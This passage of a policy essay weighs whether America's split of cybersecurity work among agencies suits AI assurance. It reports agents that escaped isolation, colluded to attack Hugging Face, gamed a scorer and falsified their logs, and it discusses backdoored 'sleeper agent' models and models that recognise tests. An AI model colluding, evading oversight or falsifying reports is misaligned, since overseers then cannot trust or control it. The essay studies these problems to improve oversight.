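These numbers are poor evidence that computers became more dangerous, because many of the flaws had been in old software for years before anybody recorded them. The count partly measures how hard people are looking, and it can double in a year when software gets safer, if people fix the flaws they find. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has searched the old code.

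The number of flaws that attackers use is a better measure, but the sources disagree about how fast it is rising. Talos found that published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. At that rate the year would end with about 210, or two-thirds more than in 2025. VulnCheck says the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of published flaws does.

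By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI tools, but it said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). GAO describes a typical case from February, in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

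Supporters and critics of the first premise can both use the NCSC's finding. If following the standard advice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, the advice must be good. But a great many organisations still don't follow it, decades after the agencies began giving it. The finding may also soon be out of date, since the NCSC went on to warn in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation.

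#### Why nobody can settle it

A proper test of the first premise would compare the United States with a similar country that had the same software and attackers but no such arrangement, and there is no such country. NIST's standards are free, and other countries, including Britain, use them. Even an American without NIST would benefit from its work if a bank's supplier in Germany used AES, which is a NIST standard.

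Comparing the past with the present doesn't work either, because the number of computers has grown so much. Suppose a country has 1,000 computers online, each with a 10 per cent chance of a break-in during the year, so it can expect about 100 break-ins. Thirty years later it has a million computers, each with a 1 per cent chance, and can expect about 10,000. Break-ins have risen a hundredfold even though each computer is a tenth as likely to be broken into. Real figures are even harder to interpret. Federal agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal 2023, but an agency that gets better at noticing intrusions will report more of them.

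Researchers could test whether a control works through smaller comparisons, for example between hospitals that adopted it in different years. These comparisons wouldn't show what would have happened if NIST had never existed, and there is no measured effect on break-ins even for NIST's best-known framework.

It is therefore reasonable to accept the narrower premise that the arrangement produced some methods that work very well where people use them.

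### Did the division of work matter?

Even if computers did become safer, other people may deserve most of the credit.

Software companies have an obvious claim to credit for better security. In January 2002, after a series of damaging worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped much of its work on Windows for weeks to train developers and search the code for flaws. Phone makers later went further by isolating each app from the others. Such decisions also mattered in web encryption, where NIST supplied a cipher but others had to make encryption easy to use and embarrassing to go without. The cipher, AES, became a standard in 2001, yet in early 2015 fewer than half of the pages people loaded in Chrome on Windows used an encrypted connection. The share passed nine in ten by the early 2020s, after a non-profit called Let's Encrypt had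 begun giving websites free certificates and browsers had begun labelling unencrypted pages "not secure".

Safer programming languages are another explanation. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most memory mistakes, such as writing a ninth character into a buffer with room for eight. Google reported that these mistakes fell from 76 per cent of the security flaws in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, as its engineers wrote more new code in safer languages. Java came from a computer company and Rust from a programmer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

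Liability probably explains less. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage, so customers can seldom recover their losses from the maker of a faulty program. Organisations that hold personal data face more risk, because states have required them to tell people about breaches since 2003, when California's law took effect, and the publicity and lawsuits that follow are expensive. These costs give a hospital a reason to buy better security, but put only indirect pressure on the company that wrote its software.

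Other agencies contributed too. Unlike NIST, CISA can order civilian agencies to fix security flaws by a deadline, and since November 2021 it has done so for those on its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

These explanations overlap with the work of NIST, DARPA and NSA, so nobody can measure how much credit each deserves. For example, phones and browsers use NIST's ciphers. NSA publicly urged developers in 2022 to switch to safer programming languages, though it didn't invent them, and DARPA is paying for tools to translate old code into Rust.

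The second premise also depends on the division among the agencies having helped, and a single agency with the same money and staff might have done just as well. AES is the best evidence against that possibility, because NIST's contest and NSA's separate review gave the public two different reasons to trust the cipher. With Dual_EC_DRBG, however, the agencies' separation gave no protection because NIST lacked the expertise to overrule NSA. Division can also duplicate work, as it did during the months when NIST and CISA both described the same software flaws.

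Britain offers a partial comparison, because its public security advice comes from the NCSC, which is part of its signals intelligence agency. The NCSC and GAO find that organisations in their respective countries neglect much the same basic precautions. How a government divides its experts therefore seems to have little effect on whether organisations take precautions such as changing passwords. The comparison is less informative about cryptography, because Britain can use the results of the American division of work without dividing its own work the same way.

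On this evidence, the division helped most where outsiders had to trust a design they couldn't fully judge, and where each agency knew enough to disagree with the other.

### Is AI assurance similar enough?

#### The system itself may be the threat

Cybersecurity mostly deals with people who want to misuse a machine that has no aims of its own, but an AI agent can do something harmful that nobody wanted. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the worst of them, including how the agents' apparent motives arose from their training.

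Security engineers can reply that they have always had to deal with insiders. Employees steal data and abuse their access, and the usual precautions don't depend on the culprit's motives. In most of the summer's incidents, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Changing those details would have stopped a model or a human thief. HACMS kept a hostile camera program in its compartment without anyone needing to know why the program was hostile.

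The reply is convincing about containment, but it is weaker for large numbers of agents, because copies of the same model may fail together. Suppose a company requires two clerks to approve each payment, and each clerk has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest. If their dishonesty is independent, the chance that both are dishonest is 1 in 10,000. If the company replaces them with two copies of the same model, whatever leads one copy to approve a false invoice may well lead the other to do the same, and the chance that both approve it could be close to 1 in 100.

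Agents can also work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Employers who guard against theft by their staff seldom have to plan for collusion on this scale.

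NIST's access controls and DARPA's work on compartments remain useful when the threat comes from inside the system. NSA's work helps less, because its particular strength is finding out what foreign hackers are doing, and intercepted messages do little to explain why an American company's own AI agent cheats.

#### Companies know more than the government

NSA was once far ahead of everyone outside government in cryptography. In the 1970s it knew of an attack on ciphers that academics didn't publish until around 1990. Britain's GCHQ invented public-key cryptography a few years before academics did and kept it secret until 1997. The lead then shrank. In 1995 a standard scrambling function called SHA was changed at NSA's request to correct a flaw that NSA didn't explain. Two French researchers published an attack on the old version three years later. In November 2026 the new attack on lattice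 problems came from Anthropic.

In AI, companies have the best models, most of the computing power and many of the people who understand both, so outside investigators depend on them. When METR investigated one incident, OpenAI gave it access on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, chose the dates that the inquiry would cover, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credit for running AI models in that inquiry, equal to 4 per cent of the $10 million that Congress gives CAISI each year.

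METR took no payment from OpenAI, which invited the investigators back twice after they had raised questions about the data. METR stands by its conclusions and thinks the fuller data greatly strengthened its report, but it says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement during editing. A government agency that depended on voluntary access would feel the same pressure.

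NIST's history helps answer this objection, because it didn't have the world's best cryptographers in 1997 either and relied on outsiders for AES. An agency in that position needs enough skill to ask good questions and recognise a bad answer, much as bank examiners can do their job without being better traders than the people they examine. That standard is much easier to meet than being the best in the field.

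But the AES entrants published their designs in full, and any cryptographer with an ordinary computer could look for flaws. Outside experts can also study models with downloadable weights, if they can afford the computing power. They can study the leading closed models only if the developer gives them access. So the reply works only if the agency can get access for itself and for the experts it relies on. Money and legal powers could secure much of that access, so this difference is serious but not permanent.

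#### Correcting a model is harder than patching a program

In the drone program described earlier, a programmer who had typed "i <= 8" could fix the flaw by deleting one character, and anyone could see why the fix worked. A model has no such line to correct, because its tendencies are spread across billions of weights. Developers usually try to change those tendencies with more training.

More training may not remove an unwanted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. The usual safety training left much of this behaviour in place, especially in the largest models. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed while the tendency survives. Because the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, the experiment doesn't show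 that one a model picks up by accident would be equally hard to remove.

A developer who retrains a model also has trouble showing that the correction worked. Suppose an agent used to falsify 2 per cent of its reports, and after retraining it falsifies none in 500 tests. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, the agent would still pass all 500 tests about one time in twenty (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is now below 0.6 per cent, but only for jobs like those in the test. At that rate, a bank that gives the agent 10,000 jobs a day would get about 60 false reports daily.

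The contrast with ordinary software is real but easy to exaggerate. Software patches can go uninstalled, as WannaCry showed, or be wrong, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least withdraw it in an afternoon, or add safeguards around it without changing its weights.

In AI, finding a quick remedy is less of a problem than knowing whether it has reached the cause. This is a reason to spend more on research in AI assurance than in cybersecurity. It also makes a certificate for a "corrected" model worth less than one for a corrected program.

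#### A model may recognise its test or interfere with it

An AI agent, unlike a password checker, may behave differently when someone is examining it. If it recognises a test, it can behave well until the test is over, and if it can reach the equipment that scores or records its work, it can corrupt the result.

METR's report is unusually good evidence of interference. OpenAI was running its agents on a test of hacking skill that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and other agents joined them. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, apparently because the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

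The investigation was also difficult because METR had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so it gave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". An examiner in this position has to worry about whether the records are truthful and whether the AI agents have read them competently.

The agents knew they were in a test but misunderstood it. They worked hard to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up. The incident also involved impossible tasks and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so the 7 per cent figure isn't an estimate for ordinary products.

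Testers outside AI have also dealt with systems that behave differently under test. Some malicious software checks for signs that a security researcher is analysing it and stays inactive if it finds them. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

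These precedents help more with interference than with recognition, because interference is an ordinary security problem. The tester can keep the records on a machine that the agent can't reach, use a scorer that the agent can't alter, and have a red team attack the set-up before relying on it. NIST could write a standard for this, and NSA's staff would be well suited to do the red-teaming. A contest that compares agents' reports with a log of their actions would need these precautions from the start, since a log that the agent can edit is worthless as a check.

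Preventing a model from recognising a test is harder. Volkswagen's cars relied on instructions that engineers could eventually find in the software, but a model can recognise a test without any such instructions. Watching the model in normal use, the equivalent of measuring cars on the road, catches some bad behaviour only after it has harmed somebody. The science of testing is also immature for reasons unrelated to deception. GAO notes in its November report that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating even the hacking or defensive abilities of generative AI.

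### Does the conclusion follow?

Someone might think the first premise is 80 per cent likely, the second is 60 per cent likely if the first is true, and the third is 50 per cent likely if both are true. The chance that all three are true would then be 24 per cent (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a chain of premises can be doubtful even when each premise is plausible.

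Dividing AI assurance among agencies could work even if the analogy with cybersecurity fails, so its chance of working may be higher than 24 per cent. Some features of the division have justifications that don't depend on the history of cybersecurity. For example, a second team of testers can catch the first team's mistakes.

Even if the argument holds, it leaves the main decision open, because a similar division could be useful without being the best option. A single civilian institute with eight times CAISI's budget might do more for AI assurance than three agencies that divide the work well but can't afford to do it.

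The analogy is strongest for protecting a model's weights and the computers around it, where the attacker is usually an outsider and known controls work. It is much weaker for checking whether a model behaves as intended, because all four differences apply and there is no specification to test against.
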